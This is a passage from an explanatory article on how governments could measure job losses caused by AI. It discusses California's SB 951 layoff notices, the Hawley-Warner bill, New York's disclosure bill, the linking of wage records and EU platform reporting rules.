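California's law requires more detail. According to the text on GovBuddy (*SB 951*, 2026), employers must disclose when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". They must list the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks they will automate and the type of system. The state will publish a summary every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the text sets no date, and California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they are passed.

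These details could give Hyman and colleagues the comparison group that their test of six "AI-driven" layoffs lacked. They could use the new notices to check whether claims from exposed occupations rise more for layoffs that employers attribute to AI than for layoffs they attribute to something else. However, the employer still decides whether to attribute a layoff to AI.

The law applies only to sites with at least 75 employees that lay off 50 or more within 30 days, so it misses smaller layoffs, as the federal notice rule does.

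Earlier drafts would also have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring or contracting for an occupation because of AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That would have included the software company that stopped buying blog posts from its freelance copywriter, if it permanently stopped using freelance writers. The final law replaces the notice with a state report on hiring, due by 1 January 2028. The report has to include at least one of four listed items, so it could omit any recommendation on such a notice.

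Even the earlier draft would have missed much of the decline in the payroll records, because a firm that hires 30 young analysts a year instead of 40 has not permanently stopped hiring them.

The Hawley-Warner bill would cover this kind of loss by requiring companies to report posts they left open because they had automated the tasks, according to Fox News. These posts are hard to count. If two firms each hired 30 analysts but only one had budgeted for 40, that firm might report 10 unfilled posts and the other none. At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that the figures would be comparable, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

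The bill has been before the Senate since November 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

New York's bill is closer to becoming law. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded companies that do business in the state, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. National Law Review (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027. Each report would cover the previous calendar year, so a job lost in January 2027 would not appear until March 2028.

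Employers object to the bill's reach. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* warns personnel chiefs that it would cover virtually every large employer with operations in the state. Reporting staff numbers and hours may cost little, since payroll systems already record them. Deciding how many of the changes are due to AI is harder, and a company that has to guess may choose whichever answer looks best.

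### Getting more from records the government already has

California did not need a new reporting law for its claims tracker. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to gather data and look for early signs of disruption from AI. The state published the tracker in response, according to his office's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), which calls it an "early warning system". In Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss*, Hyman more cautiously describes the findings as an early signal that does not call for any particular policy.

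Researchers could also learn more from the wage reports if they contained more detail. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged senators to add occupations to them. Beech notes that a growing number of states already collect extra details, such as job titles or hours. Payroll systems usually store job titles, so the main work is probably agreeing on codes and changing the states' software.

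Palagashvili also proposed linking businesses' survey answers to their later hiring and pay. The Census Bureau is well placed to do this because it already asks firms whether they use AI and holds wage reports for most of the same firms. Linking the data there would avoid the problem of ADP's coded firm names, and neither file would have to leave the Bureau. The survey covers only a sample of firms, however, so the results could be too imprecise for narrow groups.

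Linking records across agencies is harder. In 2022, Congress authorized a trial of a National Secure Data Service under the National Science Foundation. The service is meant to link records for one approved project at a time, without building a permanent database of everyone's income. A study could then follow copywriters from tax returns to wage reports. But the service does not override section 6103 or the state rules, so Congress and the states would still have to permit each use. Opponents can also point to the ICE case, in which an agency broke existing rules and the courts could not take back the addresses. The safest reply is probably to design the linked file so that no agency that makes decisions about individuals can query it.

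European governments also collect data directly from platforms. Platforms report sellers' quarterly payments to tax authorities under DAC7, but a statistical office needs a separate legal basis to use those reports. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires digital labor platforms to tell the authorities how many people work through them and the average income of those who do so regularly. The directive covers online work, but a marketplace that only introduces clients to freelancers may not count as a digital labor platform.

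The average could recover just because the people who lost the most work had quit. The directive also requires platforms to break down their worker numbers by level of activity, and a fall in the number of regular workers would be a better sign of lost income than the average.
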